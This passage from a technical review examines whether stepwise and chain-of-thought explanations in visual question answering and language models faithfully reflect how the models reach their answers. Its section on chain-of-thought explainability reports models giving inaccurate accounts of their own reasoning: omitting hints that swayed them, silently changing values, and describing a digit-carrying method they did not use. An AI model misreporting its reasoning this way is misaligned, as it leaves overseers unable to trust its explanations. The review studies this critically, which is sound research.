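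p(a′|I,q,r′) − p(a′|I,q,r),

which changes the steps and keeps the image. The effect that bypasses the steps is

p(a′|I′,q,r) − p(a′|I,q,r),

which changes the image and keeps the steps. Researchers average each effect over many questions. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use the same two definitions for text-only models, with an added hint in place of the edited image.

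### An invented example with 100 answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each about one object in a photograph, and writes out its steps before each answer. A researcher edits each object so that the correct answer changes, then has the model write new steps and answers from the edited photographs. Forty answers differ from the originals. The researcher then gives the model the original photographs with the steps it wrote for the edited ones, and 4 answers differ from the originals.

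| Photograph | Steps | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| Edited | Written for the edited photograph | 40 of 100 |
| Original | Written for the edited photograph | 4 of 100 |
| Edited | Written for the original photograph | Not tested |

These invented results suggest that the model bases its answers mostly on the image and that the steps have little influence on them. If a user corrected a false step, the answer would probably stay the same.

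The difference between 40 and 4 does not show that 36 answers bypass the steps. Changing only the steps makes them contradict the photograph, and a model might follow its steps except when it notices a contradiction. Testing the edited photograph with the old steps would help to settle this. If 37 answers changed, the direct route from photograph to answer would be enough by itself. If only 5 changed, most of the 40 would need a change in both the photograph and the steps, and the steps would matter much more than they appear to when they alone are changed.

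Some of the changes may also be due to chance. If the model samples its answers, 4 in 100 might change on a second run with the same input. The 60 answers that stayed the same after the edit may have done so because the model did not detect the edit or because it relied on something other than the object.

The numbers also don't prove that the steps are inaccurate. The steps could describe what the direct route does without affecting the answer, just as a car's speedometer shows the speed without causing it. But a mechanism connects the speedometer to the wheels. Without evidence of a similar connection between the steps and the direct route, there is little reason to trust steps that don't affect the answer.

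Real models can show the reverse pattern. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, asked seven open vision-language models which of two shapes was in front. With the written steps held fixed, swapping in an image with the opposite order shifted the answers by only 2 to 9 percentage points, compared with up to 77 when the models answered directly. Three of six leading closed models did use the image again. The pattern can even vary within one set of maths problems. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) reports that some answers depend strongly on the written steps and others not at all.

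### An early attempt at faithful explanations in VQA

Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, objected that PJ-X's post-hoc justifications did not follow the system's actual processing. Their system divides an image into as many as 80 segments, each showing an object, and weights them by relevance when it chooses an answer. A second module then writes an explanation from the weighted segments, the question and the answer.

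The VQA-X explanations were a problem as training data because the people who wrote them did not know which image segments the system would use. Wu and Mooney filtered these explanations with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients (how fast an output changes as a segment's features change) to estimate how much each segment contributes to the output. They calculated each segment's contribution to the predicted answer and to the human explanation, and used the cosine between the two lists as a faithfulness score. For a picture of a surfer, they kept an explanation that depended mainly on the surfer, as the answer did, and dropped one that depended mainly on the waves. About 30% of the human explanations did not match the segments that the answer depended on. Wu and Mooney also added a term to the training loss that rewards a higher score.

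As a further check, Wu and Mooney used LIME. For each question, it blanks out random sets of image segments 256 times and fits a linear model to find which segments affect the answer most. They then measured how closely those segments resembled the ones their system had linked to words in the explanation.

| Training explanations | Agreement with LIME (up to 3 segments) | Grad-CAM score |
|---|---|---|
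| Random sample | 0.574 | 0.38 |
| Filtered | 0.643 | 0.45 |
| Filtered, with the added loss term | 0.678 | 0.56 |

The rise in the Grad-CAM score is weak evidence of faithfulness, since Wu and Mooney selected the data and trained the system to raise that score. LIME is a better check because it is a different method and changes the input. But agreement between the segments that LIME picks out and those in the explanation is only indirect evidence. The formula divides by the total influence of the segments, so agreement could be high even if no segment had much effect and the answer came mostly from the question. Both methods also compare places in the image and ignore what the explanation claims about them. "The man is riding a wave" and "the man is falling off his board" could point to the same segments, though they give different reasons. Two ways of estimating influence may also agree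 because both miss the same things. A more direct test would be to remove the objects that the explanation mentions and see whether the answer changes more often than it does after removing other objects.

Jacovi and Goldberg list Wu and Mooney among those who conflate plausibility with faithfulness. This seems a little harsh, since Wu and Mooney reported human ratings separately from their faithfulness scores. They did, however, limit their faithfulness tests to correctly answered questions. Their explanations are also post-hoc, so "faithful" in their title means that the explanation refers to objects that influenced the answer, not that the text helped produce it.

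### Whether a chain of thought explains

Unlike a post-hoc explanation, a chain of thought can be part of the process it describes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that this does not by itself make it a trustworthy explanation. They call a chain faithful only if it is procedurally correct and accurately reflects the model's decision process. Reversing a step should change the answer, and the chain should disclose all relevant causes.

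Barez and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from language models. In experiments that inserted an answer into the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, a model wrongly calculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change. They also cite an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined a remembered pattern for numbers of about that size with ordinary addition, but when asked for its method, it described carrying digits. This case is less relevant than the others because the model described its method after answering, not in a chain that led to the answer.

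They also argue that there is reason to expect such failures in general, because these models compute many things in parallel while a chain describes a single sequence. The problem matters in practice because they estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treated the chains as a way to interpret models.

Zaman and Srivastava gave three small language models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by an option the model had not chosen. When a model switched to that option, its chain of thought omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. But the researchers argue that these explanations may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any description of a parallel computation in words must leave something out.

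To support this, they tested whether the chains that omitted the hint still affected the answer. Replacing a chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. They then measured the two effects defined above. With the professor hint, the effect through the steps was distinguishable from zero for every small model and dataset, so the chains were not merely post-hoc, though the direct effect was often about as large.

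They also drew 128 chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. With the professor hint and k = 16, this chance was almost 0.9 for one model and below 0.5 for the other two. This is weaker evidence than the measured effects because a user normally sees one chain, and a model that mentions the hint in 10% of its chains has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries.

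Zaman and Srivastava reply that extra samples hardly increased the chance of a mention when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, and they think lucky draws would have produced similar increases for every kind of hint. A low starting rate for those two hints would explain the difference just as well. If a model mentions the hint in one of every 1,000 chains, the chance of at least one mention in 16 tries is still below 2%.

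The effect through the steps shows that a chain can influence an answer, but the chain may still not tell the reader why the model gave that answer. Suppose someone adds the caption "closed" to the bakery photograph. The model writes that the shop looks dark and empty, and answers "no". Those words may well contribute to the answer, but they don't reveal that the caption prompted them. Zaman and Srivastava treat faithfulness as how well the text aligns with the computation that matters to the decision, so this chain could be faithful but incomplete. Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful because it omits such an important cause.

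The two positions have since moved closer. In a revised version of their paper, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction, a simplified account that keeps the causally important parts of the computation. A chain no longer has to be logically correct in every case, because the model may reason badly. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's definition better and allows for the explanation about the bakery's customers. The revision isn't entirely consistent, since it still lists sound reasoning among the requirements it calls jointly necessary. Barez and colleagues also note Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

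The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much a chain may leave out, which depends on what the reader needs it for. Someone deciding whether to trust the model on other photographs needs to know about the caption, so for them omitting it is as bad as a false statement. But Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint from the chain does not show that the steps had no effect.

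## Stepwise explanations built from the structure of the question

A model that writes its own chain of steps can leave out any part of the question. Deriving the steps from the question itself is one way to prevent this. *REX* (Chen and Zhao, 2022) turned GQA's functional programs into more than a million explanations this way, and newer systems train on similar steps. These explanations cover the question well, but their faithfulness depends mostly on whether the system runs the program to get its answer or has only learned to write text in the same form.

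### From a question to a program

GQA's programs use 127 types of operation, but many differ only in the attribute they deal with, such as "verify color" and "verify size". Chen and Zhao reduced them to twelve. These are the main ones:

| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Finds the objects of one kind | The tables |
| Relate | Moves to an object through its relation to another | The plate on the table |
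| Filter | Keeps only the objects with a given attribute | The white tables |
| Query | Returns the value of an attribute | The colour of the plate |
| Verify | Checks whether an object has a given attribute | Whether the plate is silver |
| Common | Finds an attribute that several objects share | Both are round |
| And, or | Combine the results of other operations | Dirty and silver |

The other four check whether an object exists and compare the attributes of several objects.

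Filter and verify both test for an attribute, but filter selects the objects that have it, while verify returns "yes" or "no". In "Is the plate on the white table dirty?", the program filters for the white table and verifies whether the plate on it is dirty. If the plate is clean, the answer is "no", but if no table is white, the program has no plate to check.

### The plate on the table

Chen and Zhao's own example is "Is the plate on the table both dirty and silver?" The program finds the table, moves to the plate on it, checks the two attributes separately and combines the results. At each operation, a template adds to the text that earlier operations have passed on. The template for verify, for instance, is the text so far, then "is", then the result of the check. Numbers such as #1 stand for regions of the image. The templates give roughly the following:

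| Operation | Result | Text passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Select table | The table, region #1 | #1 |
| Relate: plate on table | The plate, region #2 | #2 on #1 |
| Verify dirty | Yes | #2 on #1 is dirty |
| Verify silver | No | #2 on #1 is not silver |
| And | No | #2 on #1 is dirty but not silver |

The last row is the explanation for the answer "no". The reader sees it together with boxes around the plate and the table. All the results come from the image's scene graph, so no model has processed the picture at this point.

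For the wooden tray discussed earlier, the same method would name the woman, her cup and the tray, while "because it has a visible grain" names none of them. But the method's explanation would end with "is wood" and leave out the grain, because the program queries the material in a single operation. An explanation built from the question covers the question's conditions but doesn't necessarily give the evidence for each result.

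Replacing names with regions can also hide a condition in the question. For "Which side of the photo is the pink grapefruit on?", the explanation is "Because #1 is located at (0, 0.4)." The reader has to look at region #1 in the image to check that the grapefruit is pink.

### A model trained on these explanations

Chen and Zhao then trained a model to produce both answers and explanations. VisualBERT, a network that processes words and image regions together, turns the question and image into a summary vector. A classifier picks the answer from this vector, and a language generator starts from the same vector and writes the explanation word by word. For the i-th word, the generator calculates

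yᵢ = gᵢ · yᵢ(region) + (1 − gᵢ) · yᵢ(word),

where gᵢ is the probability that a region number should come next, yᵢ(region) gives a probability for each region, and yᵢ(word) gives one for each ordinary word. The region probabilities depend on how similar the generator's current state is to the features of each region.

| Model | BLEU-4 | Grounding score | Accuracy, GQA validation | Accuracy, GQA test |
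|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT, answers only | – | – | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| With Wu and Mooney's explanation generator | 42.5 | 33.5 | 65.2% | 56.9% |
| With REX's generator | 54.6 | 68.0 | 66.2% | 57.8% |

REX doubled the grounding score, which measures how well the regions in the explanation overlap with the correct ones. Accuracy rose much less, by 1.4 percentage points on the test set compared with training on answers alone.

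In a second experiment, Chen and Zhao trained the model on all the explanations first and then on only 1% of the answers. It reached 57.1% on the validation set, against 41.4% for a model trained on the same 1% without explanations. A model first trained on all the questions, without explanations or answers, reached 45.1%. However, many of the explanations contain the answer, so the model trained on them had seen far more than 1% of the answers in another form. For example, the explanation for "What kind of clothing is not short sleeved?" is "#1 is cap", and the answer is "cap".

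This does not make the explanations faithful, because the answer and the explanation both come from the summary vector, and the explanation never feeds into the answer. Deleting the generator after training would leave every answer the same. This is the common-cause pattern from the previous section.

Chen and Zhao also measured how often the explanation names the right attribute when the question doesn't contain it, and how strongly this correlates with the probability of the correct answer. For colour, the explanation was right 56% of the time and the correlation was 0.74. For relations, the figures were 29% and 0.18. They conclude that some attributes matter less to the model's decisions. The generator might instead be misreporting relations that do matter, and a correlation can't distinguish between the two possibilities. Either way, this is a serious weakness because relations connect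 many of the objects in a compositional question.

### Complete explanations in synthetic scenes

A scene graph of a photograph may miss an object or a relation. *CLEVR-X* (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by using CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes. Each scene contains three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, and the dataset records the exact size, colour, material, shape and position of each one.

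To write an explanation, their software runs the question's program on the scene graph and records the objects it finds. It then drops attributes that the question doesn't need, such as an object's colour when the question is about its material. Finally, it puts what remains into a sentence template. For example, one question asks how many cyan objects are to the right of a purple metallic ball. The answer is 1, and the explanation mentions the object counted, a cyan cylinder to the right of the ball.

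CLEVR-X has 3.6 million explanations for about 850,000 questions. Longer questions get longer explanations (rank correlation 0.89), as one would expect if the explanations cover every condition. Salewski and colleagues call the explanations complete because a reader could answer the question from the explanation without seeing the image. But they don't report every operation. If a small cube and a large cube both match the colour of a cylinder and the question is about large objects, the explanation mentions only the large cube.

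In a user study, participants chose between two explanations for the same question and image, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They picked the correct explanation 92.2% of the time when the other lacked an object needed for the answer, and 92.5% of the time when the other came from a different image. They did worst at spotting the missing object in questions that compare two counts, at 77%. Since the software guarantees that its explanations are complete, the study mainly tests whether people can follow the sentences, and the results suggest that they have some trouble with the more complex ones.

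Salewski and colleagues trained two older systems on the data. PJ-X answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, and its explanations had a METEOR score of 58.9. Wu and Mooney's system answered 80.3% correctly, but its METEOR score was 52.5. This comparison is a little unfair to Wu and Mooney's system, because the METEOR scores cover only the questions each system answered correctly, and PJ-X may have answered mostly easy ones.

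The conclusion of the paper is that counting questions were explained worst, but the results for PJ-X don't bear this out:

| Type of answer | METEOR |
|---|---|
| Attribute, such as a colour | 63.3 |
| Number | 57.3 |
| Yes or no | 55.6 |

Counts are hard to explain because the explanation has to mention every object counted, while an explanation about a colour only has to describe the right object. Some yes/no questions, such as "Are there more cubes than red balls?", require two counts, which may partly explain the low score in the last row. METEOR also measures such errors poorly. When asked whether there were any small matte cubes, PJ-X wrongly answered "yes" and wrote that there was one. This explanation scored 76.9 for its similarity to "There are no small matte cubes."

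### Teaching a vision-language model to write subtasks

More recent work has a general vision-language model write the operations itself. Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2025), in *Visually Interpretable Subtask Reasoning for Visual Question Answering*, present a model called VISTAR, which writes each operation followed by its result, with coordinates for any object it finds. For "Who is on the animal that is in the water?", the steps are:

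1. Select water: the water.
2. Relate animal, in the water: an elephant.
3. Relate person, on the elephant: a man.
4. Query the name: man.

GQA supplies the operations but not the results in this form, so Cheng and colleagues gave a language model, Llama 3.1, the question, the operations, the scene graph and the correct answer, and had it fill in the results. They discarded examples that were too long, were badly formatted or ended in the wrong answer, and trained an existing vision-language model, NVILA-8B, on 249,000 of the examples. Llama was given the answer beforehand, like the people who wrote explanations for VQA-X. But VISTAR writes its steps before its answer, so the steps can affect the answer, unlike REX's explanations.

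| Test | NVILA-8B, answer only | VISTAR |
|---|---|---|
| GQA | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| 10,000 questions from CRIC, a dataset about common sense | 60.8% | 61.1% |

The difference on CRIC is about 30 questions and could easily be due to chance. The difference on GQA is larger, but Cheng and colleagues compared VISTAR with the original NVILA-8B, so some of the gain may come from extra training on GQA. A fairer comparison would use a version of NVILA-8B trained on the same questions with answers alone. The results do suggest that writing out the steps didn't reduce accuracy, whereas Cheng and colleagues note that other models lose accuracy when asked to explain their answers.

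GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, rated 98.5% of VISTAR's operations correct, although only 64.8% of its answers on the same sample were correct. The rating doesn't cover what each operation applies to, so "select" counts as correct even if VISTAR selects the wrong kind of object. Still, the gap suggests that VISTAR usually chooses the right steps for a question and mostly makes mistakes in interpreting the image. GPT-4 Turbo also rated the reasoning as supporting the answer in 90.3% of cases, compared with 88.9% for ordinary explanations from NVILA-8B, so the strict format made little difference to how well the reasoning supported the answer.

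Human evaluators checked about 300 examples. When VISTAR's answer was correct, all its steps were correct 85.2% of the time. Mistakes in the other cases included calling a table a nightstand and finding only one of two buses. These mistakes are small, but they show that VISTAR can reach the right answer even when a step is wrong. It also struggles with operations that GQA lacks, such as reading text in an image.

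### Seven fixed steps for chest X-rays

Radiologists tend to examine every chest X-ray in the same order, so the steps of an explanation don't have to vary with the question. In *Step-CoT*, Fan, Ou and colleagues (2026) ask the same seven multiple-choice questions about each of 10,068 X-rays. They ask whether there is an abnormality, how it is distributed, what pattern it has, where it is, what its edges and interior look like, whether it affects nearby structures, and what the diagnosis is.

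The language model DeepSeek-R1 extracted the answers from radiologists' written reports and wrote a reason for each one, and a physician checked the labels. The steps therefore reconstruct a line of reasoning from its written conclusions. In one example, the reason for the first step is that "the report explicitly states no focal consolidation", which is useless as an explanation for a model that will be given only the image.

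Fan and colleagues trained several models with and without the intermediate steps. They also tested the models on a second dataset, ChestX-ray8, without further training.

| Model | Diagnosis, without steps | Diagnosis, with steps | ChestX-ray8, without steps | ChestX-ray8, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | 56.2% | 65.5% | 25.7% | 32.0% |
| CLIP | 64.7% | 69.2% | 26.8% | 34.1% |
| BiomedCLIP | 69.3% | 73.1% | 33.6% | 39.4% |

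The steps helped every model, but the diagnosis scores are less impressive than they look. According to the supplement to *Step-CoT*, 1,019 of the 1,518 test cases are normal, so a model that always answered "normal" would score 67.1%. VisualBERT scored below that even with the steps. Normal cases also make the intermediate steps easy, because when there is no abnormality, the answer to the next five questions is "not applicable". The gains on ChestX-ray8 are better evidence, since every case in that test has a disease.

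Fan and colleagues' own model, which stores each step's prediction in a memory that later steps can use, reached 78.3% accuracy on the diagnosis. Without the memory, this fell to 65.5%, which they take as evidence that the model builds on its earlier findings. But accuracy also fell on the first step, which has no earlier findings to build on, from 91.8% to 73.7%. The memory must therefore also help in some other way, perhaps during training. Each step also receives the image directly, so the diagnosis could be largely independent of the earlier predictions. A better test would be to change a stored prediction and see whether the diagnosis changes.

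On 200 cases, the model was right about the diagnosis 79.8% of the time and a clinician 73.1%. The clinician did much better on effects on nearby structures, scoring 91.0% to the model's 75.2%. Since the correct answers come from the original reports, a clinician who reasonably disagreed with a report would have been marked wrong.

### Running a program and imitating one

REX, VISTAR and a system that really executes a program can all produce the same text for the dirty plate, but they get their answers in different ways. If a system runs the program, each result is

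rᵢ = fᵢ(I, earlier results), and the answer is a = rₙ,

where fᵢ is the operation at step i and rₙ is the result of the last one. If "verify silver" had returned "yes", the "and" operation would have returned "yes" too, and the answer would have changed. The listed steps are faithful to the program by construction, because they are what produced the answer.

A model that imitates a program instead draws each step from p(rᵢ|I,q,r₁,…,rᵢ₋₁) and the answer from p(a|I,q,r). It could write that the plate is dirty, then that it isn't silver, and still answer "yes". Training makes this unlikely but not impossible. Even when the answer agrees with the steps, the model may not have used them to reach it. The program's form ensures only that the text covers the question.

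*Visual Programming* (2022) presents VISPROG, a system in which a language model writes a program and existing vision models execute its steps. Those vision models can make mistakes, and the program doesn't explain what happens inside them. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) gives an example in which someone asks whether there is a laptop or a chair made of plastic. The program locates both objects, crops the image around them, and asks an ordinary VQA model whether each one is plastic. The program is a faithful explanation of how the system found the objects, but the VQA model gives only a one-word answer about the material, with no explanation.

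An operation may also do something other than its name suggests. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) studied neural module networks, in which each operation is a small network, or module, and all the modules learn together from the final answers. For "All the dogs are black", the program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and checks that the numbers are equal. One model correctly answered "false", but its "find dogs" module had missed a dog. It seems to have merged finding the dogs with checking their colour.

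Subramanian and colleagues compared the modules' outputs with boxes that people had drawn for 536 examples. They scored the match from 0 to 1, and the networks could have scored at most 0.89.

| Network | Accuracy | Match with human boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Best combination of changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

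The flexible counting module had access to the image features, so it could do the finding and filtering itself and leave the other modules little to do. The best combination used a counting module without that access, trained the finding and filtering modules on labelled objects first, and hid the rest of the sentence from each module. Otherwise a module meant to find llamas could also use the word "eating" and find only llamas that were eating. Even then, the modules were often wrong. VISPROG should suffer less from this because its vision models are already trained for their tasks, but the study shows that running a program isn't enough to make the labels on its steps accurate.

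Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable by Design Visual Question Answering*, tried to get the same guarantee with sentences instead of program operations. They object that when a language model answers after reading a rationale, nobody can know which parts of the rationale it used. In their system, a language model lists conditions that would support each possible answer. For "Do these people know each other?", one condition for "yes" is that they are talking. A vision-language model then writes clues about the image, and the system chooses the answer whose conditions the clues support best. The system scored 71.2%, compared with 81.1% for BLIP-2, which answers directly. However, the model that writes the clues is given the question, so its clues could still be biased towards one answer for reasons that don't appear in the explanation.

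Executing programs also used to lower accuracy, though that may be changing. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, ViperGPT, another system that runs programs, scored 48.1% on GQA, although it was not trained on the dataset. *VisualCoding* (2026) describes a system that refines programs for whole families of visual problems by running them on labelled examples. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it improved accuracy by 9.3 percentage points over an agent that could use tools. Running the programs directly, the more faithful option, also gave higher average accuracy than giving the same programs to the model as text or as tools it could call.

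### Finding the step that went wrong

The best practical argument for explicit steps is that they help people find mistakes. If a system wrongly answers that the plate is silver, a developer can use the steps to check whether it misread the question, found the wrong plate or misjudged the colour, which would be impossible to tell from the answer alone.

Inspecting the steps of executed programs has worked well for diagnosing errors. VISPROG's developers inspected about 100 examples per task and found that incorrect programs were the main source of error on GQA, affecting 16% of the examples. They suggested showing the language model more examples of the questions it got wrong. Three years later, *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* reports a similar inspection in which very few programs were wrong and most errors came from the vision models. Its method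 for improving those models cut the error rate on GQA by 6%. VISPROG's steps can also help users reword an instruction that failed.

Some errors are detectable without human inspection. *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (2024) analyzes failures on a task of finding a described object. The programs sometimes crashed, and the system could report whether the object detector or something else caused the crash. With ViperGPT's set of functions, improvements to the system reduced crashes from 12.8% to 4.8%. But some programs ran normally and returned a box that didn't overlap with the right object at all, and detecting those errors requires knowing the correct answer.

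The argument is weaker for imitated programs. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of VISTAR's wrong answers to mistakes in detecting objects, such as failing to find a pair of shorts. This gives developers a useful lead and may well be right, but a wrong step next to a wrong answer doesn't prove that the step caused the answer. If someone corrected the step and VISTAR still gave the same answer, the cause would have to be somewhere else. In an executed program, by contrast, correcting one step affects every later operation that uses it.

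## Stepwise explanations generated by a learned chain

GQA's programs suit questions about objects, attributes and relations, but many questions don't break down that way. To work out whether two magnets in a picture will attract each other, a system has to see which poles face each other and know that unlike poles attract, and the question mentions neither. A model can instead learn from examples to write such steps. It can then attempt any kind of question, but it can also skip a condition or invent a fact.

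### Multimodal-CoT

*Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Multimodal-CoT, an early system of this kind built from two separately trained models with the same architecture. The rationale model takes the image and the question and generates the steps. The answer model takes those same inputs plus the steps and generates the answer. Both learned from ScienceQA's human-written explanations.

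Zhang and colleagues developed the design after their first model did worse when it explained itself. This small model, trained on the text of ScienceQA alone, scored 81.6% when it answered directly and 69.3% when it wrote a rationale first. The ScienceQA paper had attributed a similar drop in GPT-3 mainly to outputs that stopped early or reached the length limit. That doesn't seem to explain the drop here, because the outputs never exceeded 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the limit was 512.

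Splitting the work between two models raised accuracy to 78.6%, which was still worse than answering directly. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 of the wrong answers and found that 56% had rationales containing invented facts. In the magnet question, for example, the model wrote that two south poles were closest and concluded that the magnets would repel. It had not received the picture, which showed a north pole next to a south pole.

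They conclude that false rationales mislead the model into wrong answers. This can't fully explain the original drop, because accuracy was just as low (69.7%) when the model wrote the rationale after the answer, too late to affect it. Training one small model to write long texts may have made it worse at producing the answer itself.

Adding a caption of the image helped very little, raising accuracy to 79.4%. Zhang and colleagues then used a vision network to turn each image into a list of vectors, one for each patch of the picture. For every token of the text, an attention layer collects information from the relevant patches, and a gate mixes it with the text:

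H = (1 − λ) · H(text) + λ · H(image),

where H(text) and H(image) are the vectors for the text and the image, and the model calculates λ, a number between 0 and 1, from both. The results for the smaller version of the system were:

| | Without image features | With image features |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 81.6% | 82.6% |
| Write a rationale, then answer | 78.6% | 85.3% |

Adding the image raised accuracy by only one percentage point when the model answered directly, but by almost seven when it wrote a rationale first. Writing a rationale lowered accuracy without the image and raised it with the image. The image features also corrected 60.7% of the invented facts in the sample.

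It is less clear how the image helped. Either both models received it or neither did, so the gain could have come from better steps or from the answer model using the image directly. Giving the image only to the rationale model would have separated these two effects.

The answer model may also use the steps shallowly. The human rationale for the magnets ends, "So, these magnets will attract each other." An answer model trained on such rationales can learn to match the last sentence to one of the options. The steps would then affect the answer only through their conclusion.

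Word-overlap scores barely reflected the problem with invented facts. The rationales scored 90.7 out of 100 without image features and 93.5 with them on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words shared with the reference. Writing "south" instead of "north" reverses the answer but lowers such a score very little.

Of 50 wrong answers from the finished system, 80% involved errors in tasks such as reading maps or counting objects, 14% had contradictions in the reasoning, and 6% had correct steps or none at all. A larger version, with 738 million parameters, scored 90.45% on ScienceQA, above the 88.4% reported for people. The gain on A-OKVQA was smaller, from 47.9% for a text-only version to 50.6%, which suggests that the method depends on training explanations as regular as those in ScienceQA.

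### The diffusion chain-of-thought model

During training of a diffusion model, a program corrupts an example a little at a time until only noise is left, and the model learns to reverse each step. If x₀ is the original and xₜ is the version after t steps, the model learns p(xₜ₋₁|xₜ), the probability of each slightly cleaner version given the current one. To generate something new, the model starts from noise and applies the learned reverse step repeatedly. The method became popular for images, and researchers have since adapted it to text.

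Lu, Lu and Luo applied their diagnosis of a "semantic distance" between question and answer, discussed earlier, to chains of reasoning. According to their abstract, external diffusion generates an explanation for each reasoning step, and internal diffusion describes the probability of moving from the question to each step of the explanation.

In the wooden tray example, the external process might explain why the cup belongs to the woman, then why the object beside it is the tray, and then why the tray is wooden. The explanation "because it has a visible grain" leaves out the first two steps. The internal process would assign a probability to reaching each statement from the question. This addresses the right problem because it connects the explanation to the question as well as to the answer.

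However, neither process guarantees that the steps cover every condition, because a learned model has to learn to do this from examples. A high probability doesn't make a step true either. Given a question about what is beside a woman's cup, "the object is a saucer" is a very likely step, but it is false of this picture. A low probability could still indicate that the chain has jumped too far between steps, though the abstract does not mention this use.

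### The comparison with GPT-3.5

Lu, Lu and Luo report that their model beats GPT-3.5 on eight sub-tasks of ScienceQA, in both accuracy and "explanation ability", with 1% of the parameters. They add that it approaches GPT-4 and Llama.

The eight wins are probably less impressive than they sound. Zhang and colleagues break down ScienceQA scores into eight overlapping classes, which are most likely the same sub-tasks: three subjects, three kinds of context (text, image or none) and two ranges of school grades. An illustrated biology question for eight-year-olds counts towards natural science, image context and the lower grades, so a model that does well on such questions improves in all three.

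The scores that Zhang and colleagues list for other systems also put the claim in perspective:

| Model | Parameters | All questions | Questions with an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 173 billion | 75.2% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4 | Unknown | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| Multimodal-CoT, smaller | 223 million | 85.3% | 82.75% |
| Multimodal-CoT, larger | 738 million | 90.45% | 88.25% |

One percent of GPT-3.5's size is about 1.7 billion parameters. Multimodal-CoT had already beaten GPT-3.5 with 0.13% as many parameters. If the GPT-4 result in the abstract is the 84.0% in the table, a model that only approaches it would also score below the smaller Multimodal-CoT.

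GPT-3.5 was a weak baseline. It was given two worked examples, with a caption in place of each image, while Multimodal-CoT was trained on about 12,000 ScienceQA questions and received the images. A small model with task-specific training and access to the images should outperform a large general-purpose model without them, whether or not it uses diffusion. A fairer test would train the same small model on the same data without the diffusion processes.

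The claim about explanations depends on how one measures them. A fine-tuned model could easily beat GPT-3.5 on word overlap just by learning the dataset's writing style, as UnifiedQA seems to have done against GPT-3.

The abstract doesn't mention a test of the semantic gap or of faithfulness. Showing that stepwise explanation narrows the gap would require comparing coverage with and without the intermediate steps, and checking whether the difference grows for questions that need more inferences. Accuracy can be higher even when coverage is poor or the steps have no effect on the answer.

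### How errors accumulate along a chain

Every extra step is another opportunity to go wrong. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a chain of n steps is entirely correct with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 89% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |

The tray question took six steps, so a model that gets 95% of its steps right would get all six right only about three times in four. The answer may still be correct when a step is wrong, as sometimes happened with VISTAR, but the explanation is then wrong.

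Assuming that steps fail independently is optimistic. If a model mistakes the chair for the tray in step 3, all its later steps describe the chair. Suppose each step is 95% accurate until the first mistake and 50% accurate from then on. The chance of a flawless six-step chain is still 74%, but the average number of wrong steps rises from 0.3 to about 0.6.

Training makes mistakes in a chain harder to recover from, because a model usually learns to write each step after correct ones and gets no practice in continuing from a mistake. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. Multimodal-CoT has the same problem, because its answer model trained on human-written rationales and then had to rely on generated ones.

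Cao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCoT*, try to fix both problems by letting a model revise earlier steps as it goes. They borrow the idea of noise from diffusion, but here a noisy step is a readable sentence that takes the reasoning in a poor direction. For each step of a problem, they collect several candidate sentences and score them, for example by how often each one leads to a correct solution. The best candidate counts as clean, and the worse ones as increasingly noisy versions of it.

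The model then works through the problem with a sliding window:

1. It reads the question and the steps so far, including any mistakes.
2. It rewrites the last few steps in a less noisy form.
3. It adds a rough draft of the next step.
4. The window moves forward by one step, and the process repeats.

Later steps start out noisier than earlier ones, so the beginning of the chain settles first. Training favors the revised window over the unrevised one. The model still generates the words within each step from left to right, so Cao and colleagues could start from ordinary language models.

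DiffCoT was tested on text-only maths problems with three models. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it scored 39.6% with Llama3-8B, compared with 37.2% for an ordinary chain of thought, and 65.4% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 62.0%. It came first in 18 of 21 comparisons against six other methods, but never led the runner-up by more than 0.7 percentage points. Several of those methods also train on preferences between better and worse steps, so revision itself seems to add only a little.

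Revising can also spoil correct steps, and even a low rate of such errors can cancel most of the benefit. Suppose a model gets 95% of its steps right and then fixes half of its mistakes. The chance of a flawless six-step chain rises from 74% to 86%. If the model also spoils 2% of the steps that were right, the chance falls back to 76%.

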